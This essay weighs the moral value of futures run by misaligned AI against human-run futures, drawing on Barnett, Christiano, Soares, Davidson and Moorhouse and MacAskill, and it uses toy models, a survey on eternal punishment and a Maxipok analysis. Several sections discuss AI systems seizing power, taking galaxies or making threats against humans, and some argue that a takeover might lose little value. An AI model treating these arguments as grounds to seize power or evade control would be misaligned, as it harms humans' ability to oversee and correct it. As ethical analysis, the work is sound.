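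One reader objected that anyone making this trade is hoping the simulated civilisation will turn out to have roughly human values, in which case it would be aligned by luck. The disagreement is partly about words, because Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants. But the objection limits how much the example can raise a. Today's developers don't produce AI systems by rerunning evolution, and Christiano accepted that the differences make the real case very confusing.

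### Minds trained on human writing

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, quotes the PepsiCo comparison but reaches a more favourable conclusion. He argues that, to a total utilitarian, a future run by misaligned AI systems may be worth about as much as one run by humans. A utilitarian doesn't favour human preferences over others, so valuing the AI systems' part of the universe less requires some reason to expect fewer good experiences or fewer satisfied preferences there, beyond the fact that the AI systems want different things.

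The AI systems might not be conscious, but Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Most theories of consciousness are also about how a mind processes information, not about anything specific to biology. According to global workspace theory, roughly, information becomes conscious when a mind broadcasts it to many of its parts at once, and a sophisticated AI system could do that whatever its aims.

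Critics of misaligned AI often picture a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett replies that a civilisation of such systems might get real satisfaction from making paperclips, however silly the goal, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury wristwatch. For preference utilitarians, who count satisfied preferences rather than pleasant experiences, the systems' preferences might count even if the systems weren't conscious. He also thinks the picture is unrealistic. Developers train AI systems largely on human data, so the systems should pick up many human concepts of what is valuable, even if their preferences don't match ours exactly.

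The other half of Barnett's argument is that humans set a low standard for AI systems to match. Few people are total utilitarians, and wanting children is becoming less common. People mostly create other conscious beings for some further purpose, such as food. Many would also rather preserve a wild landscape than cover it with data centres full of happy digital minds. Barnett expects that people with aligned AI would mainly use it to raise their own consumption. Whether the AI workers were conscious would then depend on whether conscious workers were cheaper, as it would for workers serving misaligned systems.

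So Barnett claims that a is close to h, not that either is close to 1. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he likewise gives misaligned AI systems moral value comparable to humans'. He still supports alignment work because it would help people alive now.

Even if he is right about consciousness, a may not be positive. A reader of Christiano's argument pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour, and might be the simplest way to guide it. A superintelligence that built vast numbers of worker minds might give them pain for the same reason, and if it didn't care about suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder method. Another reader noted that an expanding AI without moral value could take galaxies that worthwhile alien civilisations would otherwise have settled. The AI half could then be worse than an empty half even if nobody in it suffered.

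### Ordinary consumption and deliberate good

Two commenters on Barnett's essay, Ryan and Rohin, think it overlooks where most of the value would come from. Ryan, who works on preventing AI takeover, expects nearly all of it to come from people or AI systems that are deliberately trying to create good lives. A computer designed to contain as much wellbeing as possible could contain far more than one that manages a factory and happens to feel something. Christiano made a similar claim in 2018. If an AI system wants some object for its own reasons, and the object turns out to have valuable experiences, he still expects too little value to matter, because nobody is optimising for it.

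Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the same point with books. Alice wants to own as many books as possible, and Bob buys them because being well read is useful to him. Alice will end up with far more, including many she never opens. If knowledge, complex systems or great feats of engineering are good in themselves, AI systems will produce some of these goods while pursuing almost any goal, but probably much less than someone who valued them for their own sake would.

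Even if altruists were a minority of humans, they could end up with most of the universe's computing power. Ryan imagines that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, reflect on their morals and want to do as much good as they can, while the other 90% compete for status. The status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth and the most attractive stars, and sell most of the computing power cheaply to the altruists. He also expects that, after long reflection, thoughtful humans would agree with one another more than with AI systems. Two parties could both try to create good experiences but differ so much about what is good that, by one side's standards, the other's efforts would be worth a hundredth as much as its own per unit of computing.

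Barnett doesn't accept that altruism has this special role, because an AI system that gives itself intense happiness for selfish reasons creates as much wellbeing as one that gives the same happiness to somebody else. He adds that if alignment makes a small human population extremely rich, a utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of AI systems with less wealth each. Ryan answers that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so about ten billion selfish humans would use the universe very inefficiently. He thinks AI systems might be no better, because current training is more likely to make them want certain outcomes than certain experiences for themselves.

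Rohin offers a simple model of why someone should expect to lose by letting AI systems replace humans. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's moral concepts. Humans hold a random thousand of them, including Rohin's, and an aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so his values get 1/1,000. A misaligned AI draws a new random collection of S sets. The probability that his are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S, so the expected weight is

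S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

The size of the AI's collection cancels out, and the outcome is a thousand times worse by his values than it would be under an aligned AI. The same holds if we judge by utilitarianism instead.

This model shows why a known foothold is worth more than a fresh draw, but the thousandfold gap depends on the numbers Rohin chose. Training on human data would probably make the draw less random, and if it made his values a hundred times as likely to appear, the gap would shrink to tenfold. Barnett also points out that ordinary generations replace each other's values, and that utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago. Rohin agrees that this is somewhat worrying, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with misaligned AI.

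Barnett's better reply is that utilitarianism may not be a rare set of values. He compares it to an interest in building pyramids. Humans aren't especially obsessed with pyramids, so we have no reason to think that aliens would be less interested in them. Creating many good experiences is also a fairly simple goal that many kinds of conscious minds might adopt. If he is right, a could match or exceed h. If the best uses of resources are very specific, having a simple general goal helps much less, because AI systems and humans would have to agree on the details too.

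Ryan added that, on Barnett's pessimistic view of how humans would use the universe, people should be eager to hand most of it to a carefully designed AI with moral views that nearly everyone finds reasonable. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) similarly argues that once AI systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, people should let them make most high-stakes decisions, and that the systems should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. But humans would have endorsed these successors, so the galaxies they ran would count as part of the human share. The proposal is therefore a way to raise h, and it gives no reason to think that systems that took their half without permission would use it well.

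### Tolerance of strange minds

People can think a is near zero without being prejudiced against minds unlike their own. Soares, for example, believes that machines can be people and hopes that humans will make friends with digital minds whose joys differ from ours. If strange artificial minds filled the universe and had their own kind of fun, he would consider that a win even if he could barely understand it. But he expects misaligned AI to fill the universe with something like tiny molecular squiggles that nobody enjoys.

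A comment on Soares's essay argues that tolerance can't close the gap, because someone who embraced every possible set of values would have no preferences at all, not even for a universe of friendship over one of squiggles. A tolerant person therefore still has to decide which kinds of difference to welcome. Soares welcomes new ways of having experiences, relationships and adventures, but a system that optimises an arbitrary target may produce none of these.

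Soares may rank random aliens above misaligned AI partly because aliens evolved. A participant in a related discussion sketched how humans could have come to care about strangers. Animals first evolved to help their relatives, then learned to remember which individuals returned favours. Later, gossip spread reputations so widely that someone who cheated one person could lose the whole group's trust. Concern for everyone everywhere could be an overextension of this habit of cooperating. The participant called this a just-so story, but doubted that an AI would go through any comparable history. However, an AI trained on human writing might learn to care about strangers without going through that history.

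Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* describes niceness as partly a direct response to what other agents want, even if their values differ from ours. Niceness could therefore justify leaving AI systems some of the universe for their own sake. But it doesn't imply that they will do anything valuable with their share, so a nice person might give them galaxies and still consider those galaxies a loss.

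### How the estimates change the verdict

The table applies the share formula to futures 2 and 3, assuming that humans make the best possible use of their share (h = 1).

| Value of a | What it could represent | Future 2 (s = 0.5) | Future 3 (one human galaxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | AI systems cause some net suffering | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| 0 | Soares's expectation, roughly | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.25 | Christiano's 2018 guess | 0.625 | 0.25 |
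| 0.5 | AI systems do half as well as possible | 0.75 | 0.5 |

When a is 0, future 2 is exactly at the threshold for a mostly-great future, so any positive value of a puts it above the threshold. Its value also stays above 0 until a falls to −1. Future 3, by contrast, is worth almost exactly a, as is future 6, in which humans are extinct. On a linear view, people with one galaxy should therefore care far more about what the AI systems value than about getting a second galaxy.

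The assumption that h is 1 flatters humans. We can instead compare a divided universe with what humans would actually have done with all of it, which is worth h. Dividing the formula by h gives

V/h = s + (1 − s) × (a/h)

In Rohin's model a/h is 0.001, so if humans keep half the universe, the future has 0.5005 of the value it would have had if they kept all of it, and "half lost" is accurate. If Barnett is right, a/h is about 1 and humans lose nothing by sharing. But V could still be tiny. If a and h are both 0.001, V is 0.001 however humans and AI systems divide the universe.

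How people treat AI systems in their own half also affects the ratio. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that it would be wrong to design AI persons who want only to serve humans, even if they serve with the greatest pleasure. He compares the result to a world with a master race and a race of self-abnegating slaves. He thinks a self-respecting person should be ready to reject other people's values and, if sufficiently oppressed, to rebel. If happy servants did most of the work in the human half, someone who shares his view would lower h, and might prefer the AI half if its inhabitants pursued their own goals. A hedonistic utilitarian would object to the servants only if some other arrangement produced more happiness.

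### What trade could add

So far, each side has decided alone what to do with its half. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that groups with different values can often do much better by trading. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a small minority wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. The essay is about trade among groups in general, but the same reasoning applies to humans and misaligned AI systems if each side can keep its promises and the AI systems can't simply take what they want.

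The simplest gains come when the two sides want different resources. Suppose star systems with habitable planets make up 10% of the universe's resources but 80% of its value to humans, while the AI systems value all resources equally. If each side gets half of everything, each achieves 0.5 of the possible value by its own standards. If humans take all the habitable systems and the AI systems take the rest, humans achieve 0.8 and the AI systems 0.9. Both are better off, even though the human share of resources has fallen from 50% to 10%. Forethought adds that groups may also differ in which locations they prefer, how long they are willing to wait, and how much risk they accept.

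Two sides might also use the same resources for both of their goals. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise. Let c be the fraction of its ideal that each side achieves if they devote the whole universe to the compromise. If each side starts with half the resources, both gain when c is above 0.5. In future 3, the AI systems already hold almost everything, so they would agree only if the compromise fell short of their ideal by less than one part in 20 billion.

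However, humans might be able to trade for small changes to the AI half. Suppose the AI systems would otherwise fill their half with unfeeling machines (a = 0), and switching to designs with good lives (a = 0.5) would reduce their output by 0.01%. In future 2, humans could compensate them with about a million galaxies, 0.01% of the human half, and the value of the future would rise from 0.5 to about 0.75. In future 3, humans could give up nearly their whole galaxy and improve only about 10,000 of the 20 billion others. Whether the switch would reduce output so little is an empirical question. If conscious designs were much less efficient, the AI systems could require more compensation than humans were able to give.

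Trade adds little if both sides want to turn as much matter and energy as possible into the most efficient form of their own favourite thing. Each side does about as well as it would with its share alone, unless some compromise happens to serve both goals. Similar values can make trade harder. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but worship different gods. Since no one can worship both gods in the same act, they may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist. An AI system that wanted happy minds of a slightly different kind might similarly be a worse trading partner than one that wanted something unrelated, though its half would probably be worth more before any trade.

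Agreement may also be easier to reach early. Forethought notes that people who are not yet rich may be content with a modest share, because their most urgent wants are easy to satisfy. Once they are very rich, any further wants may grow in proportion to resources, which makes it much harder to satisfy everyone. The terms also depend on how much power each side has and what happens if they fail to agree. Superintelligence could make contracts far more reliable than they are today, but that helps humans only if the AI systems need a contract with them.

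### Threats

Bargaining can also make the future worse. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his standards than if they had never met. If he gives in, she may spend the resources on things he considers worthless. AI systems that didn't care about suffering could use the same tactic against humans who did. The technology that made promises reliable could also make such threats more credible.

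Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage. Suppose the AI half is otherwise worth nothing, but AI systems use 1% of the universe's resources to carry out threats, and the resulting suffering is fifty times as bad as the best use of those resources would be good. The suffering then subtracts 0.5 from the value of future 2, which cancels everything humans achieve with their half. On a bounded view with low, separate caps for good and bad, carrying out a threat in a single star system could do as much harm.

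Forethought therefore expects trade to lead to a mostly-great future in only some cases. If people use even a small but meaningful fraction of the universe's resources to carry out threats, the prospects are good only on a bounded view that subtracts bad from good before applying the cap, and only if bads don't weigh much more heavily than goods. If something reliably prevents threats, trade works on bounded views generally, and linear views remain the main difficulty. Threats may be hard to prevent, because those who gain from them have little reason to accept a legal system that bans them. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

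## Can human-run futures be bad and AI-run futures still be catastrophic?

Many people who fear an AI takeover also expect humanity to waste most of the universe if it stays in charge. These beliefs are awkward to combine because the worse humanity would use the universe's resources, the less value AI systems would destroy by taking them. If humanity would use them badly enough, a takeover could even be an improvement.

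People and the successors they endorse control nearly everything in a human-run future, as in futures 1 and 5, while AI systems with other aims control nearly everything in an AI-run future, as in futures 3 and 6.

### Mistakes that nobody minds

Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or did something comparably wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. They arose from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, so greater wealth alone might not have ended them.

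Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present world already contains moral catastrophes. Tens of billions of farmed animals live miserable lives every year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Opponents of abortion would instead point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides, and socialists to inequality and alienated workers. These views can't all be right, but each implies that a single flaw already removes a large part of the world's value.

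A future civilisation could treat digital minds the way ours treats farm animals. Even if digital minds enjoy their work, death may be bad in itself, and a digital mind may die when its owner stops running it or changes it too much. Routine software updates could then cause more deaths than any war. Some people might see the mistake but be unable to correct it because a majority, or a powerful minority, preferred the existing arrangement.

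Mistakes about wellbeing can also do more harm as technology improves. Most decisions today don't depend on which theory of wellbeing is right, since money, education and health are good for people according to all the main theories. But engineers who can design minds could make one that feels bliss but knows nothing, or one that has everything it wants but feels almost nothing. If they followed the wrong theory, they could fill galaxies with lives of little value, and the inhabitants would not complain because their designers had made them content.

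A civilisation could also get the size of its population wrong. A galaxy might be filled with people who each live for a million years and are glad of it. If each extra century adds less to a life than the century before, a total utilitarian would say the same resources should have supported far more people with shorter lives. On other theories of population ethics, choosing more people with shorter lives would be the mistake. Everyone who exists might be happy with the choice in either case.

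The division of space may be especially hard to correct, because the first wave of settlement would claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever have. If whoever arrives first can keep what they claim, a few owners could end up with most of it. Power may be concentrated even before settlement begins. A commenter on *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay about the causes of atrocities, expects a chief executive or company board to control superintelligence by default, even in a democracy, unless the government intervenes while it still can. Alignment would not protect against the moral mistakes of whoever is in control, because an AI system that faithfully does what its owner wants will carry out those mistakes too.

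People could also commit permanently to values they haven't thought through. But if they keep their values open to change, those values might drift until nothing worthwhile is left. A society too anxious about moral error could also become so meddling and fearful that it loses the freedom it needs to make progress.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible errors. A liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural, as almost every country now bans most recreational drugs. It might use up its resources quickly instead of slowly and more efficiently. It might miss a chance of infinite value. They argue that there is often no option that is safe on most reasonable moral views, though they don't claim to know the right answers.

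### Five factors multiplied together

To show how one flaw could spoil a future, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model in which the value of the future is a product:

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each x measures how well civilisation does on one issue, such as the treatment of digital minds or the choice of a theory of wellbeing. The five numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is therefore 0.5, but the average future is worth only

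0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

The median future is worth about 0.009, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and even one at the 99.9th percentile is worth only about 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four issues and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, but its value is below 0.07.

These numbers are fractions of a perfect future, whereas on Moorhouse and MacAskill's main scale, a future at the 99.99th percentile has a value of 1. In the toy model, such a future is worth about 0.64 of a perfect one. Dividing by 0.64 converts the average future's value from 0.03 to about 0.05 on the main scale.

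The low average depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the original numbers, before this division.

| Assumption | Mean value | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors between 0 and 1 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Ten such factors | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Five factors that always take the same value as each other | 0.17 | 0.24 |
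| Five independent factors between 0.5 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Five independent factors, averaged instead of multiplied | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The factors seem unlikely to be independent. A civilisation that argues openly and changes its mind would probably do better than average on digital minds, wellbeing and population, while one that fixed its values too soon could do badly on all three. If the factors are perfectly correlated, the mean is more than five times as high as if they are independent. But some factors might move in opposite directions. For example, a society that gives people more freedom may find it harder to prevent suffering.

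The uniform distribution is also a guess. It makes a score below 0.1 on the treatment of digital minds as likely as a score above 0.9. Someone who thinks that a rich and free society would avoid the worst mistakes should use a higher range. If every factor is at least 0.5, the mean rises to 0.24. The number of factors is also partly arbitrary. Without any change in the world, splitting "wellbeing" into "pleasure" and "achievement" adds a factor and halves the mean.

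The assumption that the factors multiply needs a defence. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that wealth seems to follow roughly the distribution that multiplying many factors would produce. They also describe people whose lives go well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of the best lives. But the average life is usually well worth living, so this example shows that one problem can remove the advantages of an exceptional life, not nearly all of a life's value. Multiplication fits total utilitarianism better, because total wellbeing is the number of lives times their average wellbeing, and if either is close to zero, so is the total.

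None of the factors can be negative, so the model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would not solve this, because two of them, such as cruelty and tyranny, would multiply to give a positive number. The model is a good illustration of how a civilisation could do fairly well on most issues and still achieve little, but it is not evidence that an actual human-run future would be worth 0.03 or 0.05.

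### Bad compared with what?

Suppose that the best future is worth 1, and let H be the expected value of a human-run future and A the expected value of an AI-run one. If H is 0.05 and A is 0.01, a takeover destroys a large fraction of what people could expect:

(H − A) / H = 0.04 / 0.05 = 80%

But AI takeover removes only 4 of the 100 points between extinction and the best future, and humanity would have missed 95 of them anyway. One person can therefore say that AI takeover destroys nearly everything, while another, using the same numbers, can say that it accounts for a small part of what is at stake.

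The loss can also be much larger if potential means the best future still open rather than the expected one. A human-run future worth 0.05 on average might include a small chance of a future worth 1. If a permanent takeover removed that chance and left nothing better than 0.01, the loss on that measure would be 0.99.

Percentages become misleading when H is close to zero. If H is 0.001 and A is 0, takeover destroys all the expected value, but that is only a tenth of a point. If H is negative, say −0.1, and A is still 0, the AI-run future is better by 10 points. Someone who accepts those numbers can still oppose a takeover because it would kill people or violate their rights, but can't also say that it makes the future worse overall.

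The same numbers change the value of a partial share. If humans and AI systems divide the universe equally, and each side uses its half as it would have used the whole, then on a linear view the future is worth

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.03

Humans lose half the universe but only 40% of the value they could have expected. With H = −0.1 and A = 0, the divided universe is worth −0.05, which is worse than nothing but better than a universe run entirely by humans.

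"Bad" and "catastrophic" therefore need a baseline. The next table compares both futures with four baselines, using H = 0.05, A = 0.01 and a 20% chance of takeover. With these values, the expected value of the future is 0.042 before the outcome is known.

| Baseline | Human-run future | AI-run future |
|---|---|---|
| An empty universe | 5 points better | 1 point better |
| Today's world | Far better in total | Better in total, though people now alive might be dead or powerless |
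| What was expected | 19% better | 76% worse |
| The best possible future | 95 points worse | 99 points worse |

Today's world is the most ambiguous of these. On a linear view, one inhabited planet is worth almost nothing on this scale, so a galaxy-spanning future with even slightly positive value has far more total value than the present. But most people who compare the future with the present probably have in mind how individual lives go, and by that standard an AI-run future in which everyone dies is much worse than today.

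We can coherently call the human-run future bad because it falls far short of the best possible future, and the AI-run future catastrophic because it destroys most of what people could have expected. These judgments use two different baselines. If we compare both futures only with the best possible one, they fall short by 95 and 99 points, and both look catastrophic. Neither is even bad compared with an empty universe. A single baseline can preserve the contrast only if it is what people expected, and then the human-run future is slightly better than expected.

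### Two people who hold both beliefs

Soares ranks human-run futures far above those run by misaligned AI, yet he calls a future without superintelligence a huge tragedy compared with what was possible. Still, by his odds, unaided humans would have an 82% chance of reaching at least a Weak Utopia if nobody interfered with them, and he remarks that this view is much less cynical than the ones he usually hears. So for Soares, H is probably high and A is close to 0, and his verdicts hardly conflict.

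Christiano's numbers are closer to the difficult case. In 2021 he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance of success. If humans failed at alignment as badly as possible, he would expect the future to lose close to 100% of its value, though the result would probably still be better than a barren Earth.

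If every failure were that bad, Christiano's estimate would imply a 10% to 20% chance of failure. But he also said that misaligned AI accounts for only a minority of humanity's total shortfall. If it reduces humanity's potential by 20 percentage points, all the other causes together must reduce it by more than 20. He could therefore believe both that an AI-run future would be almost worthless and that most of the lost value would come from other causes. He still considered 20% an enormous loss for a single cause, since humanity can't withstand many losses of that size. Ten in a row would leave about 11% of the original value.

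Christiano's 2021 figure for complete failure seems harsher than his guess three years earlier that AI systems with other aims might recover about a quarter of the value people would lose by building them. The two may be compatible, because the earlier guess describes the average misaligned system and the later one describes the worst failure. But they give quite different values of A, so how bad he considers a takeover depends on which failure he has in mind.

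### Takeover by a person

People often compare an AI-run future with one run by humanity as a whole. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) instead compares it with a future in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize the world. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

He starts from the claim that the AI models of early 2025 met human moral standards better than most humans did. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers can watch an AI system during training far more closely than anyone watches a person, and they try to reward only good behaviour. But we should judge an AI takeover by how good the systems that would seize power are, rather than by the average system.

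AI systems could have better values than humans on average, yet those that seize power could have worse values than humans who do. Suppose, using invented scores, that a human's values are equally likely to score 4, 5 or 6 out of 10, and an AI system's are equally likely to score 1, 7 or 10. The AI system averages 6 and the human averages 5. But if only those scoring below 4.5 would seize power, a human who seized it would score 4 and an AI system would score 1. People know much less about what AI systems will value than about what humans value, so the worst AI values could be much worse than the worst human ones.

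Davidson doubts that bad values are the main reason an AI system would seize power. A system with excellent long-term goals might take over if it didn't care about rules, property or people's freedom. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to the scores, the averages of 6 and 5 would apply again. He thinks a takeover would be strong evidence that training had failed to make the system cooperative, but only moderate evidence that training had failed to give it good goals. He still thinks a takeover should make us more worried about the system's values.

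A takeover is also evidence of bad character in the human who carries it out, because people willing to seize the world are more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Humans are also capable of sadism and revenge, while an AI system with strange goals would have no reason to hurt people for the sake of it. But rulers often behave badly to gain or keep power, and one who had already won and had more wealth than anyone could use would have less reason to. Davidson also expects a superintelligence to avoid the disastrous mistakes a human might make with threats and commitments, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them as well.

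The weakest part of Davidson's argument is his assumption that future systems will resemble the ones he had seen. He acknowledges that developers may do most later training in automated environments that reward finishing tasks rather than kindness. Systems trained that way might care about making steady progress or dislike seeing a clock that shows they are late. A universe arranged to satisfy such drives could be nearly worthless. Davidson expects that developers will still include enough training in helpfulness and honesty for the systems to create a lot of value.

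In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that networks trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted. The reader gave the example of a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. People can at least describe the mistaken goal in such simple cases. The reader suspected that the goals of more complex systems would be harder for humans to recognise, but admitted to having no strong evidence for this.

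Another reader proposed that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare only worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds. AI systems that barely escaped human control are more likely to have kept some human values, so A would be higher than for the average misaligned system.

Extinction was the other main point of disagreement. One reader said that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI system with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction. Someone replied that we can't infer from history what a person with unlimited power would do, because every conqueror has needed other people. They thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone with whatever he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of the population and left the survivors powerless. The first reader still considered that much better than extinction,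 because survivors might one day change things, and added that even a selfish ruler would want some people around, since most human desires, apart from physical ones, are about other people. The reply was that a ruler might find AI companions funnier, smarter and more attractive than people.

### How many people would want to punish others forever?

*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed people in China, the United States and several other countries about eternal punishment. One statement in the survey was that the respondent would, if able, build a system to inflict endless, unbearable pain on people who deserved it. Another was that if hell did not exist, people should create it.

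About 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10% to 14% of American respondents consistently endorsed statements supporting eternal punishment. To count as consistent for the main result, a respondent had to agree with the statement about creating hell, choose "forever" from 11 possible durations, and say that at least 1% of people deserved such punishment. In China, a quarter of respondents said at least 10% of people deserve unbearable pain forever.

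The survey has weaknesses. The researchers kept only 1,084 of the 2,980 participants after removing those who failed attention checks, gave impossible answers or admitted to answering dishonestly. One critic said the Chinese sample seemed less careful than the others, so more careless answers may have remained in it. The researchers replied that someone clicking at random would rarely meet all their conditions, and that the result held when they put the inattentive participants back in. A larger doubt is that people may endorse cruelty in a survey that they would never carry out. They may also be repeating a religious teaching about hell without wanting to create one.

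Even so, a minority of this size could turn H negative. Suppose that a human-run future would otherwise be worth 0.05, and that 12% of people would use 1% of their resources to torment others. Suppose too that this torment is fifty times as bad as the best use of the same resources is good. If one random person ruled the universe, its expected value would be

0.05 − 0.12 × 0.01 × 50 = −0.01

Dividing the universe equally among everyone would not help. The same 12% of people would then hold 12% of the galaxies, and the expected value would still be −0.01. It would return to 0.05 only if the other 88% could forbid torment everywhere, including in galaxies they didn't own. This danger therefore depends less on how many people hold resources than on whether those who object to cruelty can stop it.

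The people who gain power are not a random sample either. They could be more ruthless than average, as Davidson suspects, or more cautious about public opinion, but the survey provides no evidence about that.

### Is human rule the safer bet?

The best argument for human rule is that people can change their minds. Slavery was once normal, and many people now find it hard to imagine how anyone defended it. If human values keep improving, people who had time to reflect might raise H from 0.05 to 0.3. A takeover that left only 0.01 would then lose 29 points instead of 4. Someone who thinks human-run futures are bad but correctable therefore has more reason to fear a takeover than someone who thinks they will stay bad. Even very slow progress might be enough, since delaying settlement would reduce the reachable universe so little.

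Soares also argues that when people call present human values narrow or cruel, they are judging them by other values they hold, such as fairness and compassion for strangers. Humans running the universe would therefore start with the values needed to judge their own mistakes. Training on human writing may give AI systems these values too, but nobody can yet be sure that it does, or that the systems would act on them.

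The best argument against human rule is that a mistake gets corrected only if someone notices it and can act on it. Christiano told Filan he feared that humanity might become the wrong sort of people by our present standards. Nobody outside society could point this out, and those who had taken the bad path would, almost by definition, be happy with where they were. If AI does most of the thinking, it could also change how people talk to one another and decide what they want. Christiano didn't know whether people would reach better values with AI or without it, but the possibility of a large difference frightened him.

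Human values also offer less protection than the argument from shared standards suggests. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The worst ten account for 68% of the 266 million deaths, and the essay argues that fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of those ten. The ideologies included Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism, whose most devoted followers believed that victory would bring something close to utopia. The essay describes these followers as having no moral uncertainty and treating doubt as evil. Such people are unlikely to discover their errors by reflecting.

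Some readers thought the essay overstated the role of ideology. One pointed to the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism and argued that atrocities happen mainly when one side is far stronger than the other. The reply was that overwhelming power can also keep the peace, as American power did for about 25 years after 1990, so the values of the powerful matter more. The critic answered that nobody can guarantee those values won't change, and that being able to influence a ruler who doesn't want to be influenced means having power.

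If humans rule, this is a strong reason to prefer many rulers to one. It also makes history less reassuring about a single human ruler backed by superintelligence. Foreign armies ended the Nazi regime after twelve years, but a government that controlled the whole reachable universe would have no foreign enemies. Loyal AI systems could also prevent the revolts and succession struggles that have brought down other dictatorships.

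The comparison also depends on what "safer" means. Suppose that an AI-run future is sure to be worth 0, while a human-run future has a 10% chance of being worth 0.9, an 85% chance of being worth 0 and a 5% chance of being worth −0.8. Then

H = 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.05

Human rule is better on average, but the worst outcomes occur only under human rule. Someone who gives suffering three times as much weight as happiness would value the human-run future at −0.03 and prefer the AI-run one. If AI systems were just as likely as humans to produce a future worth −0.8, by causing worker minds pain or carrying out threats, that person would prefer human rule too.

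Human rule therefore seems the better bet if many people keep enough power to object and to stop one another's cruelty, and if AI systems with other aims would probably do little of value. The case for human rule is much weaker if one person holds all the power, since that person might be one of those who want to build a hell, so Davidson could be right about a lone ruler even if the same view is wrong about humanity as a whole.

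## Does the label change what one should do?

Two people who agree on how valuable each future is, and how likely each policy is to bring it about, can choose a policy without agreeing on which futures to call catastrophes. The label matters only if they follow a rule that uses it. The best-known such rule is Maxipok, Bostrom's proposal that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

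Under this rule, the label on future 2 can determine which policy ranks first. Suppose future 1 is worth 1, future 2 is worth 0.5 and future 6 is worth 0. Policy A moves 10 percentage points of probability from future 6 to future 2. Policy B moves 6 points from future 6 to future 1, and policy C moves 4 points from future 6 to future 1.

| Policy | Gain in expected value | Gain in OK outcomes if future 2 is OK | Gain in OK outcomes if future 2 is a catastrophe |
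|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 10 points | 0 |
| B | 0.06 | 6 points | 6 points |
| C | 0.04 | 4 points | 4 points |

By expected value, the order is B, A, C. Someone who follows Maxipok puts A first if they think future 2 is OK and last if they think it is a catastrophe. Both orders are wrong because a rule with only two categories counts a half share as either a full success or nothing.

### Do futures fall into two clusters?

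Rounding does little harm if futures like future 2 hardly ever occur. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that likely futures cluster either near zero or near some very high value, and that nothing people do can move them out of those clusters. Forethought's summary of the essay, *Against Maxipok*, calls this assumption implicit in Maxipok. If it is true, almost the only way to improve the long-run future is to make the high cluster more likely and the low one less likely. An action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible benefit would then also achieve nearly 90% of the greatest possible benefit from preventing catastrophe.

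In a passage quoted in *Announcing*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are moral aims besides preventing disaster. A few counterexamples don't refute a rule of thumb, so critics have to show that Maxipok fails often or that people would do better with another rule.

Bostrom also gave a reason to expect two clusters: many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%, in which case middling futures would be temporary.

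People's selfish wants tend to level off as they get richer, while their moral aims may not. Someone who owned a galaxy would have little left to want for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could lead them to use nearly all of it for that purpose.

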